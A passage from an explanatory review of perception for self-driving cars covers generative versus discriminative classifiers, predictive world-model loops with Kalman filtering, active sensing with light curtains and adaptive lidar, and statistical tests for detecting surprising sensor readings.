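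The experiment also shows how inverting a generative model can bring the fragility back. A neural network could guess the right drawing faster, but Schott and colleagues avoided using one at test time because the network would itself be vulnerable to adversarial changes. Earlier defences used a generative model to clean up an image before an ordinary classifier read it. Kilbertus and colleagues cite three of these defences as evidence that generative models improve robustness, but according to Schott and colleagues, other researchers had already found them ineffective, and the final classifier remained as vulnerable as before.

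The method also scaled poorly. In a preliminary trial on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, it classified only 54% of the images correctly.

### Photographs and changed conditions

Better image generators later made the comparison possible on photographs. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned three text-to-image systems into classifiers. Two of these classifiers add noise to a photograph, restore it once for each label using a prompt such as "a bad photo of a dog", and choose the label whose restoration is closest to the original. The paper compares all three with more than 50 discriminative models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures.

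One set of images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with a surface made of clocks. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that follow the shape, out of all answers that follow either shape or texture. People average 96%.

| Model | Type | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Generative | 99% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion | Generative | 93% | 69% |
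| Parti | Generative | 92% | 58% |
| ViT-22B, trained on 4 billion images | Discriminative | 87% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | Discriminative | 21% | 56% |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | Discriminative | 78% | 43% |

The generative models relied on shape much as people do, but the most accurate model in the table was discriminative. That model, ViT-22B, is a network with 22 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training, and Jaini and colleagues describe its accuracy as above human level. Its result is hard to reconcile with the claim that discriminative perception is bound to break down on unfamiliar images, though its huge training set may have left fewer images unfamiliar. The three generative systems also differed from it in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of direction. The figures date from 2023, and today's models may rank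 differently.

The last row of the table also weakens the case for generative models. Stable Diffusion and Imagen are diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. Training an ordinary discriminative network on images with similar noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%, so much of the generative models' preference for shape may come from the noise. The network's accuracy fell from 56% to 43%, so a more human-like shape bias doesn't guarantee better recognition.

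*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) provides a fairer test, because the team trained every model from scratch on the same data. They studied shortcuts, which are features that happen to correlate with the right label in training. In one dataset, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A discriminative network can classify most of the training images correctly from the background, and then it has little left to learn from them. A generative model has to account for the whole image, including the bird. A pedestrian detector could learn a similar shortcut if nearly everyone in its training images were on a pavement or a crossing.

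On the hardest group of bird images, the generative classifier was right 79% of the time, against 33% for the best discriminative method. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, the figures were 91% and 78%. The generative classifier also did better on the other three tests, though by only half a percentage point on one. The comparison did not include large pretrained networks like ViT-22B, so the results don't show whether the advantage would hold against a discriminative model trained on billions of images.

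In the one test of the five that used online comments instead of images, the team could compare two networks of the same design and size. Generative training raised accuracy on the worst group from 36% to 61%, but lowered overall accuracy from 91% to 80%. The generatively trained network did not learn by removing noise, so the generative training itself seems to have made the difference in this case.

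Li and colleagues also ran simple simulations to find out when each approach does better. The generative method did better when the genuine feature was very consistent within each class. When they made that feature four times as variable, the discriminative method did better under both familiar and changed conditions. Pedestrians vary a lot in clothing, posture and size, and often carry or push things, so it isn't obvious which result would apply to detecting them on a street.

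Other recent work is also mixed. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) used an image generator to classify images. It builds pictures from coarse to fine instead of by removing noise. They did not find the robustness to changed conditions that others had reported for diffusion models. The generator could also be fragile. A disturbance too small to see changed 69% of the codes it used to represent an image, which altered its estimate of how probable the image was. They had to average over several disturbed copies to get steadier answers.

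*Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) reports that a diffusion model was more robust to noise and blur than discriminative networks, which did very well on nearly clean images. The test favours a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines training that mixes generative and discriminative objectives. Shape bias rose steadily with the weight given to the generative objective, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixtures, so designers need not choose only one of the two.

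### What it costs, and which models lead

A discriminative network classifies an object in a single pass, but a generative classifier has to test every possible label, and a diffusion model needs many passes for each one. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier diffusion classifier that used 25 samples for every label and then 250 for each of the five most likely. With ten labels, that is about 1,500 passes for a single object, while a car should process the whole scene in less than a tenth of a second. In a test with 100 labels, their own method needed 89 times less computation than a diffusion classifier and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but the computation still grows with the number of labels. Li and colleagues say that generative classifiers currently require an impractical amount of computation.

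Discriminative networks are also the most resistant to deliberate changes. Madry's team reached accuracies of more than 89% on the digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, still depend on adversarial training. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025), classifiers and object detectors built on diffusion models gain some robustness with little computation, but they are less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and altered images.

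A generative model can also help without running in the car. The 2026 work on classifier training uses diffusion models to produce extra training images and to shape what the discriminative network learns. The trained network runs at its normal speed. This could make a detector more reliable, but it would not give the system a way to check its outputs while driving.

### The top-down design still works backwards

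Jha and colleagues say in the 2022 talk that every layer of their predictive loop uses machine learning for anti-causal interpretation. They do not propose replacing object detectors with generative classifiers. They would rather predict a list of objects than individual pixels, because pixels contain irrelevant detail such as an object's colour. To compare that list with the camera image, the system still needs something like a detector to find the objects in the image. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in a bottom-up pipeline could therefore overlook the same pedestrian in theirs.

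Their design adds a comparison between the detector's output and the world model's prediction. This comparison would be useful for any component that sometimes makes mistakes, so the case for it doesn't depend on anti-causal inference being inherently fragile.

Jha and colleagues think regenerating the current image is not enough for this purpose. Some existing systems compress and reconstruct each image, and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. They consider this prudent, but note that changing a few pixels can often defeat it. Their world model also contains information from earlier frames and other sensors, so the check can be only as good as the model's predictions of those sensors' next readings.

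## How can a world model tell the sensors what to expect?

The comparison between prediction and detection is one step in a loop, which Jha and colleagues would run for every new set of sensor readings. An empty world model gives no predictions, so they build the first version from a few frames of ordinary bottom-up interpretation and any prior knowledge, such as a map. After that, each pass has the same steps:

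1. The software projects the world model forward to the moment of the next reading. It moves every object along its predicted path and allows for the car's own movement.
2. It predicts what each sensor's interpretation software will report. In the street with the van, the camera software should report a van with open road beside it, and the radar software a large stationary object at a certain distance.
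3. The interpretation software processes the new data, using the prediction to decide where to look first.
4. It returns the prediction error.
5. The software corrects the model and starts the next pass. Small errors lead to small corrections, and large ones go to a slower level of software that looks for their cause.

Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, applies the same principle as recognising digits by redrawing them to a blurred surveillance photograph of a face. The program blurs a sharp candidate image, compares the result with the photograph, and revises the candidate until the two nearly match. A car usually has an easier task, because its last world model, projected a tenth of a second ahead, is already a good candidate.

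### A lane finder with a prediction

The lane finder that Jha and colleagues describe could use the Hough transform, a standard method in which each bright pixel adds a vote to every straight line that could pass through it. The lines with the most votes are probably lane markings. A program that tested positions up to five metres on either side of the car in one-centimetre steps, with 60 angles at each position, would have about 60,000 candidate lines to consider in every frame.

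Now suppose the world model contains a left-hand marking 1.80 metres from the car's centre, with the car drifting towards it at 0.3 metres a second. The model predicts that the marking will be 1.77 metres away in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. If the lane finder searches only 15 centimetres on either side of that position, at five angles, it has 155 candidates left. It finds the line at 1.79 metres and returns an error of 0.02 metres.

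The narrow search also works better on worn paint. In a search of the whole road, a faint marking may get no more votes than a shadow or a seam in the tarmac, so the program has to ignore lines that weak. Near the predicted position, few other lines could be mistaken for the marking, so the program can accept a weaker line. If the paint disappears altogether, the program can keep the lane in the model for a while and increase the lane's uncertainty.

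Searching for a lane line only near its predicted position can be dangerous at roadworks, where workers may paint a temporary line half a metre from the old one and leave the old one visible. The new line lies outside the search area, so the lane finder follows the old line and reports almost no error. An engineer can reduce this risk by making the lane finder search the full width of the road every few frames, though this uses some of the computing time that the prediction saved.

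### Choosing between a bicycle and a pedestrian

The rival bicycle and pedestrian models that might have helped in Tempe fit into the same loop, which compares their prediction errors.

Suppose lidar detects an object at the edge of the road. The bicycle model predicts that it will travel along the road, staying the same distance from the kerb. The pedestrian model predicts that it will move 0.7 metres into the road over the next half second, at a walking pace of 1.4 metres a second. It moves 0.6 metres into the road, so the errors are 0.6 metres for the bicycle model and 0.1 metres for the pedestrian model.

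If the combined error of prediction and measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical size) of 0.25 metres, the likelihood of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/(2 × 0.25²)). That gives about 0.056 for the bicycle and 0.92 for the pedestrian, a likelihood ratio of roughly 16 in favour of the pedestrian. Even if the software had started with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a bicycle, the odds would now be about 5.5 to 1 in favour of a pedestrian, a probability of 85%.

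This calculation only ranks the models on the list. An electric scooter, which has no model on the list, would move 2 metres in the same half second if it crossed at 4 metres a second. The odds would then shift towards "pedestrian" by a factor of about 100 million, even though the pedestrian model's prediction was 1.3 metres out, more than five times the typical error. The software therefore has to check the size of the smallest error as well as which model produced it.

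### The Kalman filter

For positions and speeds, engineers have used a loop of this kind for decades. Jha and colleagues note its strong similarity to the Kalman filter, which many trackers already contain. The filter stores an estimate of the state, z, and a variance, P, which is the square of the estimate's standard deviation. A minus sign marks a predicted value and a plus sign a corrected one, and o is the new observation. One pass of the filter is:

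- Predict: z⁻ = F z + u and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q
- Compare: e = o − H z⁻
- Weigh: K = P⁻ Hᵀ (H P⁻ Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
- Correct: z⁺ = z⁻ + K e and P⁺ = (I − K H) P⁻

The matrix F describes how the state changes between readings, and u adds the effect of the car's own movement. Q is the uncertainty that builds up in the meantime, since other road users may brake or turn. H converts a state into the reading the sensor should give, so it is a small causal model of the sensor. R is the variance of the sensor's errors, and I is the identity matrix. The gain, K, determines how much of the prediction error the filter adds to its prediction.

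When the state is a single number that the sensor measures directly, F, H and I all equal 1, and the gain is P⁻/(P⁻ + R).

Suppose the filter last estimated that a parked van was 20.8 metres ahead, with a variance of 0.15. The car travels 0.8 metres before the next reading, so the predicted distance is 20.0 metres. Q adds 0.10, which makes the predicted variance 0.25. The sensor then measures 20.6 metres, also with a variance of 0.25.

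- The prediction error is 20.6 − 20.0 = 0.6 metres.
- The gain is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.
- The new estimate is 20.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 20.3 metres.
- The new variance is (1 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.125.

The standard deviation has fallen from 0.50 to 0.35 metres because the estimate now combines two sources. For the next pass, the filter predicts 19.5 metres, with a variance of 0.225. It also predicts how large its errors should be. For the current pass, their variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, a standard deviation of about 0.7 metres, so an error of 0.6 metres is unremarkable.

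The result depends heavily on the two variances. The table repeats the same reading with different values.

| Situation | Predicted variance | Sensor variance | Gain | New estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal confidence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 20.30 |
| Poor sensor, as in fog | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.10 | 20.06 |
| Uncertain model | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 20.54 |
| Overconfident model | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 20.02 |

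In the last row, the filter gives the sensor almost no weight. This can happen if an engineer sets Q too low, because each pass then reduces the variance and little is added back between readings. A top-down system can fail in the same way if its designers underestimate how often the street will change unexpectedly.

Sending predictions to the interpretation software can also make the world model overconfident. Jha and colleagues suggest that the world model could send its prediction as a prior and receive a posterior in return. In the example, the sensor's software would return 20.3 metres with a variance of 0.125. If the world model treated this as a fresh measurement and combined it with the prediction again, it would get 20.2 metres with a variance of 0.083. Because the prediction would be counted twice, the estimate would be too close to it and the variance too small.

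### What type and intent change

A Kalman filter gives the exact Bayesian answer when the state changes linearly and the errors follow bell curves. Engineers can adapt it to curved paths with approximations such as the extended Kalman filter. Jha and colleagues also want the state to include each object's type and intent, which are harder to fit into the method.

In one second, a woman standing at the kerb will either still be there or have walked about 1.4 metres into the road. If both are equally likely, a single bell curve has to centre on her average position, 0.7 metres into the road, where she will almost certainly not be. The planner therefore needs two separate predictions, each with its own probability.

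The number of combinations also grows quickly. If each object can be one of three types and have one of four intents, it has 12 possible descriptions, and ten objects together have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. The software can treat objects that are far apart separately, but it often has to consider nearby objects together, because a cyclist's next move may depend on whether a car door opens. Bayes' rule requires p(o), the probability of the data summed over every possible state. Including positions and speeds turns this sum into an integral that nobody can calculate exactly in a moving car.

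### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces this calculation with a search for a good approximation. An engineer chooses a family of simple distributions, q(z), such as bell curves with an adjustable centre and width. The software then adjusts q to make the following quantity as small as possible:

J(q) = average of [−log p(o | z)] + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The average is over states drawn from q. The first term measures prediction error, since it is large when those states predict the data badly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q has moved from the prior. Minimising their sum balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior.

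This works because J(q) equals the divergence between q and the true posterior, minus log p(o). Since p(o) doesn't depend on q, any change to q that lowers J(q) also brings q closer to the posterior, and the software never has to calculate p(o).

For the van 20 metres ahead, the part of J(q) that depends on the centre of the bell curve, m, is (20.6 − m)²/0.5 + (m − 20.0)²/0.5. Starting at the predicted distance of 20.0, the software repeatedly calculates the slope of this expression and moves m downhill by 0.05 times the slope. The first three estimates are 20.12, 20.19 and 20.24, and later ones approach 20.3, the Kalman filter's answer. Minimising J(q) over the curve's width gives the same variance as the filter, 0.125. The filter calculates both values in one step from a formula, so variational inference is worth using only when no such formula exists.

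The approximation can leave out possibilities that matter for safety, because the divergence penalises q heavily for including states that the posterior nearly rules out but only lightly for omitting states that the posterior allows. A single bell curve fitted to the woman at the kerb therefore tends to cover one possibility, perhaps that she will wait, and omit the other. A safe approximation should cover both, even if it also includes some unlikely states. Engineers can use a mixture of bell curves or keep separate candidate models, as in the bicycle example, but each addition takes more computation.

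### Pixels, features or objects

The loop can compare predictions with data at several levels. At the lowest level, the model predicts the sensor's raw readings. A camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about 6 million colour values, and predicting them requires the colour of every car, the texture of the road and the position of each shadow. When a cloud covers the sun, most of these values change. A distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high fills only 0.05% of the image, so the total pixel error is a very poor indicator of whether someone has stepped into the road.

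Lidar readings are easier to predict because they depend mainly on geometry. The model can calculate how far each beam should travel before it hits a surface. Rain, glass and dark materials still cause errors, but changes in daylight affect lidar much less than they affect a camera.

The features inside a neural network offer a middle level. The detector already calculates them, and they can stay the same under some changes in lighting. But the system needs another learned network to predict them, and an engineer can't easily tell what a large error in feature 212 means for the road ahead. Retraining the detector also changes the features, so engineers have to train and test the predictor again.

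At the object level, 50 objects with ten numbers each require only 500 values. An error such as "0.6 metres further away than predicted" has a clear meaning, and the planner uses the same terms. Jha and colleagues favour this level, though they say experiments are needed to determine the best choice. The drawback is that the comparison starts only after the detector has run. If the detector deletes every box that scores below 0.5, the patch beside the van, with its score of 0.4, never appears as a prediction error. The loop would also have to receive the low-scoring boxes and match them to the predicted objects.

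Predictions can also come from a level above single objects. In the 2022 talk, Jha and colleagues describe a higher layer that recognises situations such as open freeway, roadworks or a crash. The layer below acts as a sensor for this higher one. A model that recognises roadworks could widen the search for lane markings before the temporary lines appear.

### Changing what the sensor records

A world model can also send commands to the sensor itself. *Active perception* (Bajcsy, 1988) defines this approach as the study of modelling and control strategies for perception, where the models cover the sensors, the processing software and how they interact. In her account, control depends on both the raw signal and what the system has recognised so far. A camera that turns towards a half-seen object is active in this sense even though it emits nothing, while a lidar that repeats a fixed scan is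 not.

Pointing and zooming trade coverage for detail. A camera with 2,000 pixels across a 100-degree view has 20 pixels per degree, so a person half a metre wide and 100 metres away is about 6 pixels wide. If the camera zooms in to 20 degrees, the same person is about 29 pixels wide, but the camera covers only a fifth of the original view. Lengthening the exposure just before a tunnel avoids the lag of automatic exposure, which normally reacts after the image has become too dark, but a longer exposure also blurs moving objects.

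Radar engineers have studied the trade-off as a problem of dividing time. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) explains that a radar that can steer its beam quickly has to divide limited time, energy and bandwidth between following known targets and scanning for new ones. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2025) expresses the choice as a single score, −(total tracking cost) + β × (scanning performance), where β sets how much tracking performance the designer is willing to lose to find new targets sooner.

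In that work the radar starts a new track after three matching detections in four successive scans. If each scan has a 90% chance of detecting a new object, and the scans are independent, the chance of starting a track within four scans is 95%. If the radar cuts its scanning time so far that the chance of detection per scan falls to 60%, the chance of starting a track drops to 48%.

*Adaptive Resource Management in Cognitive Radar via Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2025) found the same tension in a learned schedule. It gave more time to distant targets, which are harder to track, and used any remaining time for scanning. The learned schedule tracked known targets better than any fixed schedule tested, even one that spent 90% of its time on tracking. But fixed schedules that spent less than 90% on tracking found new targets faster.

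### Aiming a curtain of light

A programmable light curtain makes the choice of where to look unusually explicit. It sweeps a vertical sheet of laser light across the scene while a camera exposes one column of pixels at a time. Each column records a bright spot only if there is an object where the column's view crosses the sheet. The software controls the mirror that steers the laser, so it can place these crossings almost anywhere, forming an invisible wall in a chosen shape. The device detects only objects that touch this wall.

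Ancha, Raaj and colleagues (2020), in *Active Perception using Light Curtains for Autonomous Driving*, used a detector's uncertainty to aim the curtain. A cheap lidar with a single beam first gave the detector a rough view. For each location on the ground, the detector produced a probability p that an object was there, and the software converted it to an entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

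Entropy is highest, at 1, when the score p is 0.5. A location with a score of 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97, and one with a score of 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14. The software therefore aims the curtain at the weak detection that a fixed threshold would delete. It chooses the wall with the highest total entropy that the mirror can trace without exceeding its maximum speed, then adds the new points to the data and runs the detector again.

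They tested this on simulated streets, because real datasets lack the dense measurements needed to calculate what a curtain would have detected. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed objects and false alarms. On the Virtual KITTI dataset, the single-beam lidar scored 39.9. One curtain raised this to 58.0, and three raised it to 68.5. One curtain placed at a random distance raised it only to 41.3, so most of the gain came from aiming the curtain well. On the SYNTHIA dataset, one curtain raised the score from 60.5 to 68.8, and two more added less than half a point.

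The most common failure was a mistake made with high confidence. In one scene the detector took a tree for a car and gave it a high score. The high score meant low entropy, so the software aimed the first few curtains elsewhere, and the false detection remained until the sixth. In other scenes a curtain might never reach the error. The experiment supports sending commands to the sensor, but it doesn't test the full loop that Jha and colleagues propose, because the scenes were static and the software used the detector's current uncertainty instead of a prediction of the next frame.

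### Lidar that follows known objects

Shoouri, Tavakoli Taba and Kim (2025), in *Adaptive LiDAR Scanning*, added prediction over time. They point out that an ordinary lidar scans the whole scene at full density in every frame, regardless of what it measured before, and that automotive lidars use 10 to 100 watts while a camera uses 1 to 5. Their network uses information about objects in the last four frames to forecast where objects will be in the next, and chooses which parts of the view to scan densely. The lidar scans the rest sparsely, while the cameras still record the whole scene.

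On nuScenes, a standard collection of recorded drives, this removed 66% of the lidar measurements. Average precision fell only from 67.9 to 67.5, and with sharper camera images it rose from 70.3 to 71.0. On a second collection, from Lyft, the average stayed the same, but precision rose from 20.5 to 25.2 for pedestrians and fell from 31.4 to 23.0 for motorcycles and from 54.7 to 50.2 for trucks.

These averages include every object in every frame, and most of those objects, unlike the woman behind the van, have already appeared in earlier frames. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore measured first sightings separately in *CARE*. They built a simplified version of history-driven scanning and tested it on 4,148 moments in nuScenes when a new object appeared. A full scan detected 24.5% of these objects in their first frame. With 35% of the measurements, history-driven scanning kept 93% of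 the full scan's performance across all objects, but only 70% on first sightings.

Their remedy uses the camera to find objects that the lidar's forecast missed. The software projects the forecast objects into the camera image and matches them with the camera's detections. A detection without a matching forecast is in effect a prediction error, and the software reserves 30% of the lidar's measurements for the directions of these detections. It assigns any unused measurements at random. First-sighting detection rose by 5.2 percentage points when the lidar made 10% or 20% of its usual measurements, and by 4.3 points at 35%. Detection across all objects fell by 0.8 points at 10% and 0.5 points at 20%, but rose by 0.6 points at 35%.

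Most of the benefit came from the camera. A version that reserved measurements for every camera detection, including objects the lidar was already tracking, did equally well on first sightings. Excluding those tracked objects changed overall detection by less than one point, although it helped more in crowded scenes.

Gong and colleagues also gave the history-driven method the true next position of every object it was following. These perfect forecasts improved first-sighting detection by at most half a point. Modeling known objects more accurately does little to help detect unknown ones, so improving the prediction step alone would not have helped the woman behind the van.

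A simulated version of that scene used 10% of the measurements and had a pedestrian emerge from behind a parked vehicle. The history-driven car detected the pedestrian at 11.9 metres and braked in three of five runs. With the camera reserve, it detected the pedestrian at about 15 metres and braked every time. At 30 km/h, the extra distance gives the car nearly 0.4 seconds more. No run ended in a collision. The simulated camera received the pedestrian's true outline, apart from errors the team added deliberately, so a real detector might do worse.

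### Delay and computing

Commands to a sensor have to arrive before it takes the next reading, and they rely on information from an earlier one. On the test vehicle used by Gong and colleagues, the camera information was 0.11 to 0.14 seconds old on average when the software chose where to scan, but in the slowest 5% of cases it was at least 0.42 seconds old. A car at 30 km/h travels 3.5 metres in 0.42 seconds. Some delay is tolerable, since camera detections half a second old still improved first-sighting detection by 2.6 to 5.3 points in the nuScenes test.

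How much computation this adds depends on the design. Even with Shoouri and colleagues' prediction network added, total computation fell by about 3%, because the detector had fewer lidar points to process. Light curtains can require more computation, since the detector has to run again after each curtain. The test vehicle had little time to spare for extra computation. In a separate session with artificial camera images, its slowest 1% of frames took about 98 milliseconds or longer, against a limit of 100.

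### Searching where the model predicts nothing

The more serious risk is that the sensor stops measuring places where the world model contains nothing. An unexpected object there produces few readings, so there is little or no prediction error. In a session when the test vehicle's camera had failed, Gong and colleagues found that newly appearing objects received as few as 1 to 5 lidar measurements, compared with about 120 in areas the system was already following.

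The usual remedy is to reserve part of the sensor's time for unguided search. In *Active Safety Envelopes using Light Curtains with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Ancha, Pathak and colleagues, 2021), a neural network predicted where the nearest surfaces would be, and the device placed a light curtain there. It also placed curtains at random, and if one of these hit an object, the detected position replaced the forecast.

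If one random curtain detects an object with probability p, then n independent curtains detect it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The team calculated p from the object's shape and position and the physical limits of the device. For typical objects of each class in KITTI, a collection of real street recordings, four random curtains gave at least a 90% chance of detection. Four curtains take about 67 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 0.6 metres. Independence is easier to justify here than for a detector's errors in successive frames, because the software chooses each curtain's position at random. But the calculation assumes that the object reflects enough light and is in view, so it does not apply to a person hidden by a van.

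In simulated streets, removing the random curtains roughly doubled the error in the estimated surfaces, from 0.057 to 0.122 on the team's scale. Using random curtains without any forecast raised it to 0.148. Using both works better because the forecast follows known surfaces efficiently and the random curtains find the ones it missed.

Undirected search doesn't always help, however. Gong and colleagues got worse results when they reserved lidar measurements for a fixed, evenly spaced pattern than when they used history-driven scanning alone, which already filled its unused measurements at random. A likely reason is that a light curtain needs only one bright return to register a surface, while their lidar detector needs many points on the same object to recognise it. Sparse beams may hit a pedestrian several times without producing a detection.

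The world model should also distinguish areas the sensor sampled without detecting anything from areas it did not sample. One way is to raise the probability of an object in each unsampled area over time, until the uncertainty is high enough for the software to direct the sensor there again. The "ghosts" that Jha and colleagues place in hidden areas could serve the same purpose. A ghost behind the van would prompt the software to aim the lidar at the van's rear edge before anyone appeared there.

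## Which faults does prediction error reveal, and which does it hide?

Aiming the lidar at the van's rear edge helps only if the software can tell a pedestrian from an ordinary measurement error. Every prediction is slightly wrong, so the software needs a limit above which an error counts as a surprise. Jha and colleagues don't specify one. Engineers who use Kalman filters have a standard test for setting this limit, which works because the filter predicts how large its errors should be.

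### A test for surprise

The software squares the prediction error, e, and divides it by the variance it expects, S:

d² = e² / S

For a single measured number, S is the variance of the prediction plus the variance of the sensor. If a reading contains several numbers, such as a distance and an angle, the formula becomes d² = eᵀ S⁻¹ e. When the model is correct and the errors follow bell curves, d² follows a chi-square distribution, so in 95% of readings it stays below 3.84 for one number, 5.99 for two, and 7.81 for three.

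For the parked van 20 metres ahead, the expected variance was 0.5. An error of 0.6 metres gives 0.36/0.5, or 0.72, which is normal. An error of 4 metres gives 16/0.5, or 32, which is a surprise. The limit of 3.84 corresponds to an error of about 1.4 metres.

*Mutual Information Surprise* (2026), which compares several definitions of surprise for autonomous systems, connects this test to information theory. One common definition it compares is −log p, where p is the probability of the observation, so rarer readings are more surprising. If the errors follow a bell curve, this quantity rises in proportion to the squared error. But rarity alone can mislead. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, every throw has a very improbable result, but none is a reason to revise one's ideas about the board.

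The chi-square test covers only objects that appear in both the prediction and the reading. If the model predicts a car and the detector finds nothing, there is no distance to test. The software can instead use the detector's past performance to calculate how likely the miss was. If the detector normally finds such a car in 95% of frames, one miss has a probability of 5%, and three in a row have a probability of 1 in 8,000 if the misses are independent. An object that appears where the model predicted empty road needs a similar calculation, based on how often the detector reports things that aren't there.

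### How many false alarms a driver would get

A correct model still fails the 95% test in one reading out of twenty. At ten frames a second, the software tests each object 36,000 times an hour, so it raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour for each object. With 20 objects in view, it raises about one false alarm per frame.

An engineer can require three surprises in a row, or raise the limit.

| Rule | False alarms per object per hour | Smallest error that counts | Added delay |
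|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 3.84 | 1,800 | 1.4 m | None |
| Three readings in a row above 3.84 | 4.5 | 1.4 m | 0.2 s |
| One reading above 17.6 | 1 | 3.0 m | None |

At 30 km/h, the car travels 1.7 metres during the 0.2-second delay. The higher limit avoids the delay, but the software would then treat a 2-metre error in a pedestrian's predicted position as normal.

The figure of 4.5 also holds only if errors in successive readings are independent, and they often are not. If one large error made another 50% likely in the next reading, the same rule would raise 450 false alarms an hour.

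Waiting for repeated misses before reacting can use up most of the time available. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the tracker would keep the misses from the planner for 0.9 seconds, leaving half a second before the crash. A system that treated each miss as a prediction error could start slowing down during those 0.9 seconds, but it would also slow down for some misses that the detector was about to correct.

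### Is the sensor wrong, or the model?

A large error doesn't reveal its own cause. Jha and colleagues suggest looking at which sensors disagree with the prediction, and for how long.

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, or a few similar ones, for a few frames | A reflection or a misread image | Ignore the sensor for a while and rely on the others, or extrapolate |
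| A whole class of sensors, or errors that persist | Fog, glare or faulty hardware | Find another source of the same information, or move the car |
| Many different sensors | The surroundings changed in a way the model did not predict | Correct the model, or rebuild it |

They group the responses into adjusting the sensors, adjusting the model and adjusting the world. When cameras lose the lane markings in fog, for example, the software might work out where the lanes are from the movements of neighbouring cars, which radar can still measure. When low sun dazzles the cameras, the car might change lanes to get into the shade of a truck, which counts as adjusting the world because it changes the car's place in it. If the hardware itself has failed, they leave the problem to the fault-tolerant computer that runs the whole system.

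The rule about a single sensor would work badly for the woman behind the van, because software that ignored the camera for a few frames would discard the earliest evidence of her. Gong and colleagues instead aimed extra lidar measurements at unexplained camera detections, and so detected more new objects. A sensible design would therefore treat an unexpected object differently from an unexpected position, and check for the object before dismissing the sensor that reported it.

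Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested the idea of ignoring surprising sensors. Their program uses a learned world model to predict the next state of the scene. It measures surprise by how far a new observation moves the estimated state from that prediction, and uses the combination of sensors that moves it least. In the CARLA driving simulator, the team added noise, glare, jitter or delay to up to five inputs. The program generally scored higher than an ordinary version, one trained on noisy images and one trained to cope with missing sensors. All of them did worse when the inputs were delayed.

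In these tests, at least one input was always free of faults, and the simulator supplied several of the inputs as overhead maps, which a real car would have to build itself. Tests with sensor noise would also not reveal one weakness of the selection rule. If only one sensor detects a real but unexpected pedestrian, the rule is likely to leave that sensor out, because it chooses the combination that agrees best with the prediction.

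Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a single-sensor version that rejects an image when the model reconstructs it unusually badly. The car then acts on the model's own predictions. This can cover a brief fault but not a long one, because the predictions gradually drift away from the real scene. The team suggests the car could use that time for something cautious, such as pulling over.

*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) separates the possible causes more directly by scoring how badly a world model reconstructs recent images and, separately, how uncertain its forecasts are. High reconstruction error alone would suggest a problem with the camera or an unfamiliar scene, while high forecast uncertainty alone would suggest that the model cannot predict what happens next. The software uses both scores to adjust its confidence that the car will stay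 safe.

Engineers already use simpler checks for a vehicle's own motion. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a racing car with a monitor that checks for lost sensor signals, inconsistent speed measurements and abnormal prediction errors. The monitor can switch the car from normal driving to a degraded mode or an emergency stop. A car's position and speed follow well-known physics, so they are much easier to model accurately than a pedestrian's behavior.

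### A slower level of reasoning

Finding the cause of a surprise sometimes requires knowledge that no sensor can supply. Jha and colleagues therefore add a second level of software, slower than the prediction loop, that takes over when large errors persist and uses explicit rules and logical reasoning. They compare this arrangement to the psychological theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one.

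In their example, a car follows a van on a freeway. The camera software labels the van correctly until the car is close enough for the camera to resolve a picture of a bicycle on the van's rear, and then it changes the label to "bicycle". The world model had predicted a van, so the prediction error is large. The second level, which contains a rule that bicycles may not use this freeway, keeps the original label.

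Such rules are useful evidence, but people break them, as the crash in Tempe showed. The second level should therefore use "no bicycles here" to lower the probability of a bicycle rather than to exclude it, and the planner should avoid the object whichever label it has.

The second level can also use disappearances to infer that something is blocking the view. In June 2020 a Tesla in Taiwan crashed into an overturned truck. Jha and colleagues point out that a detector might fail to recognise such a truck, but the truck would still hide vehicles that the model already contained, and each disappearance would be a prediction error. In the 2022 talk, they suggest that the software could then add an unidentified object to the model where the view seems to be blocked. This would work less well on an empty road, with no vehicles to disappear, although the lane markings behind the truck would still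 vanish.

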